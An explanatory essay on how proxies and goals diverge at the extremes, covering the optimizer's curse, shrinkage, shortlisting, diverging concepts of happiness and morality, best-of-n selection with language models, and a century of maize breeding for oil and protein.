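Mixtures of populations can produce a reversal even if the relationship between X and Y is constant within each group. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disorder that raises X to an average of +4, with an SD of 1, and lowers Y. People with the disorder make up about 6% of those above +3, 61% of those above +4 and 98% of those above +5. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including no one with the disorder. Wadlow's height is a real example. If researchers can identify the groups, they can fit each one separately, but a scatterplot doesn't show who belongs to which group.

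Two variables can also be related differently within groups than across the whole population. One of Lewis's readers noted that less religious countries tend to be healthier, while within rich countries religious people often live longer. A curve fitted to the pooled data could bend just because the mix of groups changes along X.

### The dispute over too much talent

Many psychologists have argued that good qualities become harmful in excess. Grant and Schwartz (2011), in *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, collected evidence for this pattern, an inverted U, and Pierce and Aguinis (2013), in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, proposed it as a general principle. Some of the evidence shows only a plateau. In another paper titled *Too much of a good thing*, Ilies (2011) reports that the link between two personality traits and job performance disappears above a certain level, which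 is lower for simpler jobs.

The best-studied case is talent in sports teams. In *The too-much-talent effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) argued that when a team has too many stars, they compete for status and coordinate badly. They measured talent in national football teams by the share of players with elite clubs, and in NBA teams by the share in the top third of the league for estimated contribution to wins. In both sports, a quadratic curve relating talent to performance turned down when top talent exceeded roughly half the team. They found no downturn in baseball, which requires less coordination.

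Gula, Vaci and colleagues reanalysed the NBA data in *Never Too Much* (2021). The quadratic peaked at 52% top talent, but only 27 of the 297 team-seasons were beyond that point. In the two-line test, the upper line was flat. They then extended the data to 64 seasons and 1,417 team-seasons. The quadratic term was again significant, but the peak moved to 62%, with only 13 team-seasons beyond it. The upper line now sloped upwards. A logarithmic curve, which flattens without falling, usually fitted better than the quadratic.

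Long, Graf and Bilalić (2024), also titled *Never Too Much*, examined 780 team-seasons in seven European football leagues. They found no reversal, whether they defined top talent as the best 35% of players or the best 10%, though the benefit of more talent diminished under the strictest definitions. Talent and success had a correlation between 0.80 and 0.88, presumably in part because the player ratings come from the same matches that decide a team's points. The study covers clubs rather than national teams, whose players have less time together to learn to coordinate.

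These results are good evidence against the claimed reversal in the NBA, where the longer record shows success still rising among the most talented teams. The evidence is less direct for national football teams. The results don't cover teams made up entirely of stars in either sport, and no NBA team in the 64 seasons had more than 67% top talent.

### Why tests cannot cover a region without data

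Suppose every observation has an X below +3. For any rule that fits these observations, we can construct a second rule that is identical below +3 but falls steeply above it. Every possible dataset from below +3 has the same probability under both rules, so no test of such data can distinguish them, however large the sample. The same holds for the noise and for any percentile of Y.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a more gradual version of this. The further a conclusion is from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. In the table, the three curves differ by at most 0.4 at −2 and 0.3 at +2, but by 3.5 at +6.

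Extrapolation therefore always requires an assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, suggest assuming that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. In the quadratic example, the slope falls from 1.0 at −2 to 0.2 at +2. If it stays in that range beyond +2, the average Y at +6 must be between 1.6 and 4.8, but the true value is 0. Applying the assumption to the curvature instead gives exactly 0, because a quadratic has constant curvature. For the levelling curve, however, the curvature assumption gives at most 1.3, when the true value is 1.6. Data from below +2 can't show which version of the assumption is right.

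In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) rescale both variables to the same distribution and assume instead that the median of Y then becomes nearly linear in X at the edge of the data. Their method can guarantee accurate predictions some distance beyond the data, but only if that assumption holds. They note that researchers modelling insurance losses or fire risk often assume that the effect stays constant above the highest observed value.

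Knowledge of the mechanism can help justify such an assumption. An engineer who knows the wind speed at which a gauge stops working properly knows not to trust its readings in a hurricane, even before seeing any. Without such knowledge, researchers can collect data at the extreme, as the precocious-youth researchers did to test for an intelligence threshold. This may be impossible when optimization produces cases that nobody has seen before. For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option whose proxy score is high, but not so high that the option falls far outside the conditions in which people learned to trust the proxy.

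## Choosing the best option with an imperfect measure

Under the normal model, the option with the highest proxy score is the best bet, even though at least one other option is probably better. The endnote to *Why the tails come apart* applies this to choosing charities and careers. Lewis compares the choice to betting on which of two men is better at basketball when you know only that one is 6'11" and the other is 6'4". You should bet on the taller man.

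Three ways to judge such a choice are the chance that it is the best option, its expected value, and its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option on average. The table gives all three for picking the top scorer on a proxy when the proxy and the goal follow a bivariate normal distribution. Value and regret are in SDs of the goal.

| Options | Correlation | Chance of picking the best | Expected value | Regret |
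|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.4% | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 38% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 21% | 4.38 | 0.49 |

At a correlation of 0.5, widening the search from a thousand options to a million makes the pick about ten times less likely to be the best option. It also increases regret, the gap in value between the best option and the pick. But the pick's expected value rises by half, which is what matters to a donor who wants to do good. Regret rises only because the best of a million options is so much better than the best of a thousand.

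### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be sensible, but its true value tends to be lower than the estimate. Suppose a donor estimates the value of 1,000 charities, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent error. If the true values have an SD of 1 and their correlation with the estimates is 0.5, the estimates have an SD of 2. The highest estimate then averages 6.48, but the true value of that charity averages only 1.62. No single estimate is biased, since each error is as likely to be negative as positive, but the charity with the highest estimate probably has a large positive error.

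Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have an SD of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then needs less luck to come first. When neighbouring true values are 1 SD of error apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. When they are 3 SD apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the chance is 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because the overestimates in the original paper were too low.

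The overestimate is largest when all three options are equally good, which is also when the choice can't be wrong. Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate, not in the decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how the two are connected. The winning estimate exceeds the pick's true value by more than it exceeds the best option's true value, and the difference is the regret. In the charity example, the estimate is 4.86 above the pick's true value and 3.24 above the best option's, so the regret is 1.62.

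The overestimate does harm when someone compares the winner with an option that wasn't among the candidates. For example, a company might test ten new versions of a web page, all exactly as good as the current one, whose performance it knows precisely. The best-looking version will appear to beat the current page by 1.54 standard deviations of the measurement error, on average. The company may then pay to switch and gain nothing.

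Repeatedly choosing the option with the higher estimate doesn't make the errors cancel. Gelman and two colleagues studied plans that involve many separate decisions, each between two options. If the two options are always equally good, the higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The value of a plan with a hundred such decisions is overstated by the same average amount per decision.

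The older term "winner's curse" comes from auctions and contract bidding. When several builders estimate the cost of the same job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money. The mathematics is similar in Smith and Winkler's problem, although there one person estimates several quantities rather than several people estimating the same one.

### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average of the pool:

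corrected estimate = w · estimate + (1 − w) · average

w = Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(error))

In the charity example, the average is 0 and w is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The winning estimate of 6.48 becomes 1.62, which matches the pick's true value on average. If true values and errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is the average true value of all options with that raw estimate. Knowing that an option was chosen for its high estimate adds no information about its true value beyond the estimate itself, so we don't need to correct further for the selection.

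Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a case where this reasoning fails. If a company tests a single change several times and reports only the tests that went well, it is selecting for favorable errors, since the true value is the same in every test. Shrinking each reported result would not remove the bias this creates.

The correction requires the average true value, the spread of true values and the size of the errors. Someone who knows the size of the errors can work out the other two from the estimates. In the charity example, the estimates have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 3, so the true values must have a variance of 1. That last figure has a standard error of about 0.18 with 1,000 charities and about 1.9 with ten, so ten charities provide almost no information about how much to shrink the estimates.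 Berman and colleagues add that shrinkage can understate the winner's value when one option really is far better than the rest.

The formula also assumes normal distributions. When Mudd and colleagues simulated true effects with very heavy tails, simple shrinkage did worse than no correction because it cut the rare large effects too much. Their own method shrinks extreme estimates less. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, using the first run to predict the second. Simple shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and their method reduced it by 21%. The second runs also contain noise, which no method could predict, so the true improvement was probably larger.

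When errors are heavy-tailed, it is right to trust extreme estimates less, because they are more likely to be mistakes. Trusting them more worked on Meta's experiments, but it would work badly for a donor whose most impressive estimates come from spreadsheet errors.

### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged, which is why Lewis's advice holds in the normal model. Shrinkage also narrows the gaps between estimates. In the charity example, it reduces the average gap between the top two from about 0.6 to 0.15. If extra money does less and less good at the top charity, a donor should therefore move on to the second one sooner than if they relied on the raw estimates. Lewis tentatively raised the idea of spreading donations in this way.

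If some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinkage can change the ranking. Suppose that the errors have an SD of 0.5 for half of the 1,000 charities and 2 for the other half, while true values have an SD of 1 in both halves. The charity with the highest raw estimate almost always comes from the less reliable half and has an average true value of about 1.4, whereas the one with the highest corrected estimate almost always comes from the more reliable half and has an average true value of about 2.7. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu as showing more generally that the top-rated option can be predictably the wrong one if reliability varies enough.

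### Testing the leading candidates again

Examining several leading candidates more closely can reduce the regret. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, measuring the goal directly for the top two and keeping the better one raises the average result from 1.62 SD to about 2.0 SD. The table also includes longer shortlists.

| People measured directly | Average goal of the person chosen | Chance that the best person is on the shortlist |
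|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 50 | 3.0 | 49% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100% |

Measuring ten people directly removes about two thirds of the regret, although the best person is usually not among them. An employer using a single test would need one with a correlation of about 0.83 with the goal, given to all 1,000 people, to do as well. The gain is large because the ten have similar proxy scores but differ widely on the goal.

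Nagaraja and David worked out the distribution of the highest goal score on such a shortlist in 1994, and a year later Joshi and Nagaraja studied how close it comes to the highest score of all. Khorrami Chokami and Kratz give the result for normal variables. For a fixed shortlist of k people from a very large group, the best goal score is roughly

ρ · (highest proxy score) + √(1 − ρ²) · (highest of k independent normal values)

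For ten people out of 1,000 this gives 2.95, which is too high because it treats all ten as having the top proxy score. The formula still shows the limits of a short list, because only the first term increases as the group grows, and it increases ρ times as fast as the highest goal score in the whole group. Among a million people, a shortlist of ten yields about 3.6, while the best person averages 4.9.

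The second measurement is seldom perfect either. If its correlation with the goal is 0.8 and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, using both scores to choose from a shortlist of ten gives an average of about 2.4. Choosing among the ten by the second score alone can be worse than having no second test. If that test's correlation with the goal is only 0.2, the average is about 1.56, slightly lower than from hiring the top scorer on the first test.

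*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models an employer who shortlists applicants using rough estimates of their quality, then learns the true quality of those on the list. If the estimates are noisier for one group, a short list of the applicants with the highest estimates contains too many people from that group. The paper proves that balancing the groups on a sufficiently short list improves the quality of the people hired.

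### When one option seems best for two aims

In a 2016 essay, Lewis applied the same reasoning to arguments about where to give money. In the essay's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he learns that his listener cares more about human welfare, he replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this a surprising and suspicious convergence. The best option for one aim is rarely the best for another, even if options that are good for one tend to be good for the other, so Oliver may be defending a conclusion he reached for other reasons.

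Suppose there are 1,000 places to donate, and their value for the arts has a correlation of 0.5 with their value for welfare. If the opera is best for the arts, there is a 4.4% chance that it is also best for welfare. Suppose everyone in Oliver's position would claim that it is best for welfare too if that were true, and one in five would claim it if it were false. Then only about 19% of the people who make the claim are right. So we can be suspicious of the claim without assuming that most opera lovers are biased.

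A biased person can still be right, and Lewis recommends listening to the arguments. Oliver needs separate evidence that compares the opera with the leading options for welfare. Without it, the opera would be the best guess for welfare, though very probably a wrong one. Estimating welfare directly will usually lead to a better choice, unless the direct estimates are so poor that the proxy correlates more strongly with true welfare than they do.

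Lewis was mainly criticizing donors who become convinced that the far future matters most, then argue that the poverty or animal charities they already supported are also the best way to improve that future. Lewis admitted making such arguments for poverty charities.

It is less suspicious for the same option to be best for both aims if there are few options or the correlation is very high. With only two options and a correlation of 0.5, for example, this happens two times in three. Lewis notes that it would be less surprising if the best 100-metre runner were also the best 200-metre runner than if they were also the best discus thrower.

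Lewis also lists heavy tails as an exception, but heavy tails in each variable separately are not enough, because they don't change how the options rank. A shared cause that produces the extremes of both variables, such as a storm that covers two weather stations, does help.

One reader also pointed to a shared cause in response to Lewis's example of veganism, which some advocates call the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. Animals use much of their feed to move and stay alive, so replacing meat with plants saves land and water and cuts emissions. The same fact doesn't explain why vegan food would be healthiest or taste best, so those claims need their own evidence. Another reader pointed out that "vegan" describes a large class of diets, which could include a different best diet for each aim. Lewis agreed that this makes it less surprising for vegan diets to come out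 best on every aim, but replied that they are still a minority of all possible diets.

The claim that the best option for one aim is also good for the other is much less suspicious, since this is usually true. Someone who values both aims equally can do better by ranking the options on the sum of the two scores. With 1,000 options and a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked option averages about 2.8 SD above the mean on each aim, although it is often not the best for either.

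## Concepts that agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones

Ranking options by the sum of two scores requires deciding how much each score counts. Nobody has made that decision for a word such as "happiness". In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander extends Lewis's observation from measured quantities to the meanings of words, and then to morality.

### Two people, one word

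Alexander's first example is strength. Grip, arm and leg strength are correlated, so it is useful to have one word for all of them. Everyone can agree that Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman without specifying which kind of strength they mean. The word is less useful for comparing two very strong men, because one may have stronger arms and the other a stronger grip.

On this view, happiness also covers several correlated properties, including satisfaction with life, frequent positive emotion and a sense of meaning. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These cases don't show which property the word refers to, because the rich man has more of each. Two children can therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until they compare, say, a Finn who is satisfied but seldom cheerful with a Costa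 Rican who is cheerful but less satisfied.

Alexander illustrates this with a scatter plot of positive emotion against subjective well-being. A red line and a green line run up through the points at slightly different angles. Each line represents one person's concept of happiness, and a country counts as happier the further along the line it falls. Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4 on the red line, but Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5 on the green line. A line of best fit wouldn't settle which country is happier, because nobody knows how to measure the two properties on a common scale or whether they are equally important.

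A position along such a line is a weighted sum, so we can calculate how often two people would disagree. Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023), in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, found an average correlation of 0.36 between the two among individuals. Suppose one person counts satisfaction twice as heavily as meaning, and another does the reverse. Under the bivariate normal, the correlation between their happiness scores is

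(4 + 5 × 0.36) / (5 + 4 × 0.36) = 0.90

They would agree 86% of the time about which of two random people is happier, but only 38% of the time about who is happiest in a group of 1,000, and 21% of the time in a group of a million.

This is the pattern Alexander describes, although the disagreement is mild. The person one of them ranks happiest out of 1,000 would rank about fifth, on average, by the other's standard.

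Alexander also suggests that two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ. If the questions compared random pairs, that much agreement would mean the two scored happiness almost identically, and they would pick the same person as happiest about 99% of the time, even among ten billion people. The suggestion makes more sense if people mostly ask easy questions, such as whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea.

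### Which country is happiest

Alexander's national rankings apparently come from Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*, which quotes the same survey question. In that article, the Nordic countries rank highest on life satisfaction, Latin American countries such as Paraguay, Guatemala and Costa Rica on positive emotion, and African countries such as Togo and Senegal on meaning. Alexander also says Australia does well on depression, but the article doesn't mention Australia. On depression, it reports only that rates are highest in the United States and that Finland also does badly, though other estimates put Finland near the world average.

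More recent figures show how much the top-ranked country depends on the question asked. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by where people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* gives the share of people who had various experiences the day before they were surveyed. The table combines these with the older survey on meaning.

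| Question | Leading countries |
|---|---|
| Place on the ladder, 2023–2025 | Finland (7.8), Iceland (7.5) |
| Enjoyment, 2024 | Denmark (93%), Paraguay (92%) |
| Smiling or laughing a lot, 2024 | Indonesia (92%), Senegal (91%) |
| Learning or doing something interesting, 2024 | Senegal (82%), Philippines (76%) |
| Feeling well rested, 2024 | Vietnam (92%), Malaysia (90%) |
| Important purpose or meaning, 2007 | Togo and Senegal among the highest |

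Latin America's lead on positive emotion was clearer when Alexander wrote. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that the region had seven of the top ten countries, though Gallup cautioned that this might partly reflect a cultural tendency to focus on the positive. Costa Rica now ranks fourth on the ladder, so it is no longer a good example of a cheerful but less satisfied country. Paraguay, which ranks 57th, is a better one.

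Questions meant to capture the same overall judgement can put different countries first. In *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) compared the ladder with questions about how satisfied people are and how happy they usually feel. Among 22 countries and territories, Indonesia came first on satisfaction and happiness but fifth on the ladder. Sweden came second on the ladder but in the middle on the other two.

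Helliwell and colleagues rank 147 countries. In a group that size, the country with the most positive emotion is probably not the one with the highest life evaluation, even if the two measures are as closely related as grip and arm strength.

The rankings for meaning need another explanation. If two measures are positively correlated, the leaders on one should usually be above average on the other, but Togo and Senegal, which are among the leaders on meaning, rank 131st and 107th on the ladder. Sameer and colleagues cite a study of 132 countries that found a correlation of −0.33 between average meaning and average life satisfaction. They suggest that people in poor countries rely more on religion to cope with hardship, which gives their lives meaning without making them satisfying.

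### Whether meaning costs happiness

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated for individuals too. Guzey argues that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle for an important goal, so each added unit of meaning takes away a unit of positive emotion. Guzey's examples are a start-up's chief executive, who feels both crushing stress and great purpose, and soldiers who hated war but also loved it. Guzey then adds other kinds of lives to the diagram until the trade-off disappears, and concludes that nobody can survey every way of living, so writers will choose the points that suit their story.

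Large surveys, however, contradict the negative correlation. Nearly all the findings Sameer and colleagues collected on individuals' sense of meaning were positive, with no clear difference between satisfaction and mood. *The Role of Meaning in Life Within the Relations of Religious Coping* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.47 between meaning and positive emotion. Under the normal model, about one person in seven at +2 SD in meaning would have below-average positive emotion. Guzey's executive and soldiers are therefore compatible with a positive correlation.

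Other parts of a good life are also correlated. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, asked over 200,000 people ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. The consistency of the answers implies that the average correlation between two questions ranged from about 0.24 in Egypt to 0.7 in Hong Kong. Some of this correlation may arise because some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

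Guzey's trade-off is more plausible for particular choices. *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect* found in an experiment that exposure to these values lowered positive emotion but raised people's sense of meaning. Something can raise one property and lower another even if the two are positively correlated across people.

It is less clear how much people's weights differ. *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health* compared how people in several countries ranked signs of flourishing, and found that countries differed on only one, having people around who care. But individuals can differ widely even when national averages are similar, and Alexander's argument depends on those individual differences.

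### Why measurement doesn't settle it

Grip strength and arm strength are separate measurements, and who scores highest on each is a matter of fact. Two people can also agree on every survey result for Finland and Paraguay but still disagree about which country is happier, because they mean different things by "happier." One of Alexander's readers called the phenomenon regression to the mean, but that doesn't show which measure "happiness" refers to.

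Researchers could choose the measure that best tracks everything else people value. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compares two measures this way. But researchers must first decide what counts as flourishing, and VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide it into parts.

Saying which measure one means is usually enough. Helliwell and colleagues distinguish happiness as an emotion from happiness with one's life, and note that people answer questions about the two quite differently. The problem is harder in morality, where people have to choose what to do even if they can't agree on what "good" means.

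### Moral theories

Alexander uses the writer Nassim Taleb's terms Mediocristan for familiar cases and Extremistan for cases beyond them. In Mediocristan, utilitarians (who want to maximize total well-being), religious believers and people who follow fixed moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. In Extremistan, Alexander's caricature of a utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer spends all available time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

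Alexander rightly doubts that this is a case of the tails coming apart. If two theories' ratings of possible worlds followed a bivariate normal distribution with a positive correlation, the best world by one theory should still be better than average by the other. But a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable. Alexander therefore compares moral theories to rail lines around San Francisco that share a track as far as West Oakland, then end on opposite sides of the map. In Garrabrant's taxonomy, this divergence is extremal rather than regressional Goodhart.

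According to Alexander, moral theories agree on familiar cases because people find a theory plausible when it fits the cases they already agree on. The theories may still diverge on other cases, just as curves fitted to data from a limited range may diverge outside it. But this agreement doesn't prove that they must.

Utilitarians who weigh pleasure and suffering differently can have opposite ideals. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, contrasts classical utilitarians, who count both pleasure and suffering, with negative utilitarians, who focus on suffering. Even a negative utilitarian who gives pleasure no weight will agree with a classical utilitarian on many ordinary policies, because measures that reduce suffering often make life more pleasant too. But that negative utilitarian would see no way to improve on an empty world, since it contains no suffering, while a classical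 utilitarian would prefer a world full of bliss.

Other moral disagreements don't fit a weighted sum. Guzey mentions lexicographic preferences, in which no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another, just as no number of good deeds would cancel an unforgivable sin. Guzey also notes that many sets of rules treat a walk in the woods as morally neutral, while a strict utilitarian might condemn it as time not spent helping others. Guzey no longer considers these good arguments against Alexander, but the examples show that moral theories can differ in structure as well as in weights.

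Everyday agreement may also be narrower than the rail map implies. Someone replying to Carlsmith points out that people's values already conflict in ordinary politics. People mostly agree about easy cases such as charity and theft, but they disagree about abortion, taxes and eating meat without imagining a transformed universe. One of Alexander's readers argues that moralities diverged mainly after 1800, as technology gave people new options. That may be true of factory farming, but people fought over religion long before then. Alexander's conclusion can still hold if theories agree more in familiar cases than in extreme ones, but extreme cases can't be the only source of disagreement.

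The conflict can also arise within one person. Alexander wants to satisfy all the theories at once, and so finds a world repugnant if it perfectly satisfies one theory and violates the others. Alexander considers this a problem only for people who think that ethics depends on our conception of morality. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could do what is right, but would still have to find out what that is. They couldn't learn which theory is correct from cases on which every theory agrees.

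### Slightly different values without limits

Carlsmith asks what would happen if someone with enormous power pursued one set of values to the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that human values are fragile and that leaving out one element could ruin the result. If boredom were left out, for example, the ideal future might be a single perfect experience repeated forever. Carlsmith reconstructs this reasoning as a form of extremal Goodhart. A powerful optimizer searches far beyond the options people normally consider. Two similar goals may diverge there, and the best option by one may be no better than a random option by the other.

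Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to AI, but Carlsmith observes that it would cover humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept perfect experiences inside a simulation, an outcome Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value. If every small difference in values were ruinous, most people would be as dangerous to one another as the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. People could not even trust their own future selves, whose values might shift after they read a book or fell in love.

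Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and thinks that many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to assume that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". The argument for fragility also doesn't establish when or why the agreement between similar goals breaks down.

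One reader objected that if other people's different values were such a threat, ordinary population growth would make each of us worse off, when it probably makes us richer. Another replied that everyday life is Mediocristan, where nearly everyone wants the same basic things, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Population growth under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if one person controlled everything.

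A stronger reply is that many people want other people's values to be satisfied too. If my values include the satisfaction of yours, then pursuing mine, even to an extreme, also helps you. This works only if people still care about others after reflecting on their values and gaining power, which the reader who proposed the reply considered plausible but not certain.

People can also share a good outcome without caring about each other. In another reader's example, everyone wants plenty of food and doesn't care whether others starve, yet they could all support a machine that feeds everyone. The example depends on appetites having a limit, because people who always wanted more would compete for whatever was left.

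One of Alexander's readers proposes a more cautious approach, which is to scale the rival theories so that they agree on familiar cases, then choose the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. If the present world is one of the options, the choice should be no worse than the present by any theory on the list, though it could still be terrible by a theory that was left out.

Carlsmith concludes that the danger comes partly from imagining anyone with unlimited power. People with different values already live together, in part because laws, incentives and rival powers stop any of them from imposing an ideal world on the rest. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power is not enough by itself, because it may not protect those with too little power to bargain.

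## Selecting among existing options versus creating new extreme ones

A donor who ranks 1,000 charities picks one that already exists. Ranking doesn't change the charities, so the relation between estimated and true value across the pool still holds for the charity at the top. The formulas for regression to the mean and for double winners rely on this.

Correlations measured among existing options no longer apply when an optimizer can alter those options. Suppose a factory wants workers with strong arms and uses grip strength as the proxy. It can hire the applicant with the strongest grip, who will probably have strong arms too, because body size and fitness help with both. Or it can give an average worker a hand exerciser, which strengthens the grip but does little for the arms. This second approach is an example of causal Goodhart. The correlation of 0.63 among the 147 workers comes from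 grips that developed in the usual ways, so it isn't evidence about grips strengthened by the exerciser.

Changing the options can also push the proxy to values that would almost never occur in the population. If the proxy is normally distributed, only about 1 person in 10²³ is more than 10 standard deviations above average, so nobody has observed the goal at such values.

### Putting both on one scale

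KL divergence measures, in nats, how far a new probability distribution has moved from the original. To calculate it, we divide each outcome's new probability by its original probability, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the new distribution. For example, choosing at random from the top half of a population instead of from the whole population makes everyone in that half twice as likely to be picked, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

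Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers use it with language models, which can write many answers to the same question. Compared with a single draw, best-of-n makes a candidate at percentile u (written as a fraction) n · u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, both equally likely, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many answers it draws. The formula is exact if scores are continuous and no two candidates have the same score.

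KL divergence also limits how far any method can raise the proxy. If the proxy is normally distributed, its average can rise by at most √(2 · KL) SD, as Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The most efficient method shifts the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width, and a shift of s SD produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats.

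| Candidates n | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy, best-of-n | Average proxy, most efficient shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 5.06 |

If the bivariate normal relationship still holds after the shift, the goal rises by ρ times as much as the proxy. At ρ = 0.5 and 5.9 nats, best-of-n raises the goal by 1.62 SD, close to the 1.72 SD from the most efficient shift. Under this assumption, a larger shift would raise the goal further.

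Stronger optimization soon goes beyond the range of the data. A shift of 10 SD corresponds to a KL divergence of 50 nats, which best-of-n could reach only with about 10²² candidates. A correlation measured on a few thousand candidates can't rule out the risk of extremal Goodhart that far out.

A small KL divergence in the proxy scores isn't enough for safety either. Suppose a training programme raises every worker's grip by 3.44 SD and leaves their arms alone. The distribution of grip scores moves by 5.9 nats, the same as if the factory had hired for grip in the most efficient way. But hiring would also have raised average arm strength by about 2.2 SD. We can see this difference only if we measure both variables. Training moves their joint distribution by 9.8 nats, because strong grips with ordinary arms are rare in the population.

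Mroueh gives a condition under which the goal can't fall far behind the proxy. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε for every candidate, best-of-n loses at most about 2ε of its gain. But this requires a limit on the error for candidates nobody has seen yet, which is hard to establish.

### Maize bred for oil and protein

Plant breeders do both kinds of optimization. Within a generation, they select from the plants they have. They then cross the selected plants, which produces plants the original population didn't contain, and select again.

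The longest experiment of this kind in higher plants began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins started breeding one variety of maize into separate strains for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes results from more than 100 generations. The selection was mild, since the breeders kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment.

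By generation 61, the strains' averages were beyond anything found in unselected maize. By generation 100, the high-oil strain's oil content had risen from 4.7% to 22.4%, an increase of more than 40 times the SD of the original ears. If the original population had followed a normal distribution that far out, fewer than 1 ear in 10³⁰⁰ would have contained so much oil.

The breeders could reach that level because oil content depends on many genes. Dudley reports an estimate equivalent to 69 genes, with the favourable version of each making up about 22% of the copies in the original maize. If the genes were inherited independently, the chance that a single set of chromosomes carried all 69 favourable versions was about 1 in 10⁴⁵. Crossing the best plants in each generation brought more of these versions together. New mutations may also have helped, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the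 Genomics Era*.

The early rates of change were a poor guide to the later ones. For nine generations, oil rose by about 0.22 percentage points a generation in the high strain and fell by 0.21 in the low strain. The low strain could not have kept falling at that rate, because it would have run out of oil in about 22 generations. From generation 59 onwards, the high strain was still gaining 0.16 points a generation, while the low strain had almost stopped changing.

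Traits that breeders weren't selecting for also changed, but not always in proportion to the selected trait. The original maize had 10.9% protein and 4.7% oil. After 70 generations of selection for low protein, one strain had 4.4% protein and 3.1% oil. Over the same number of generations, the strain selected for high protein reached 26.6% protein. A straight line through the first two points predicts 8.6% oil for that strain, but it had 4.8%, almost the same as the original maize.

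The oil strains are harder to interpret. Protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% over 70 generations in both the high-oil and the low-oil strain. But the researchers started adding nitrogen fertilizer at generation 53, so breeding may not explain the whole increase.

The relation between protein and starch was much more consistent. In crosses between the high-protein and low-protein strains, the correlations between the two ranged from −0.82 to −0.96. Between generations 67 and 99 of the high-protein strain, protein rose from 22.8% to 26.9% and starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%. Some trade-off is inevitable because both are measured as shares of the same kernel.

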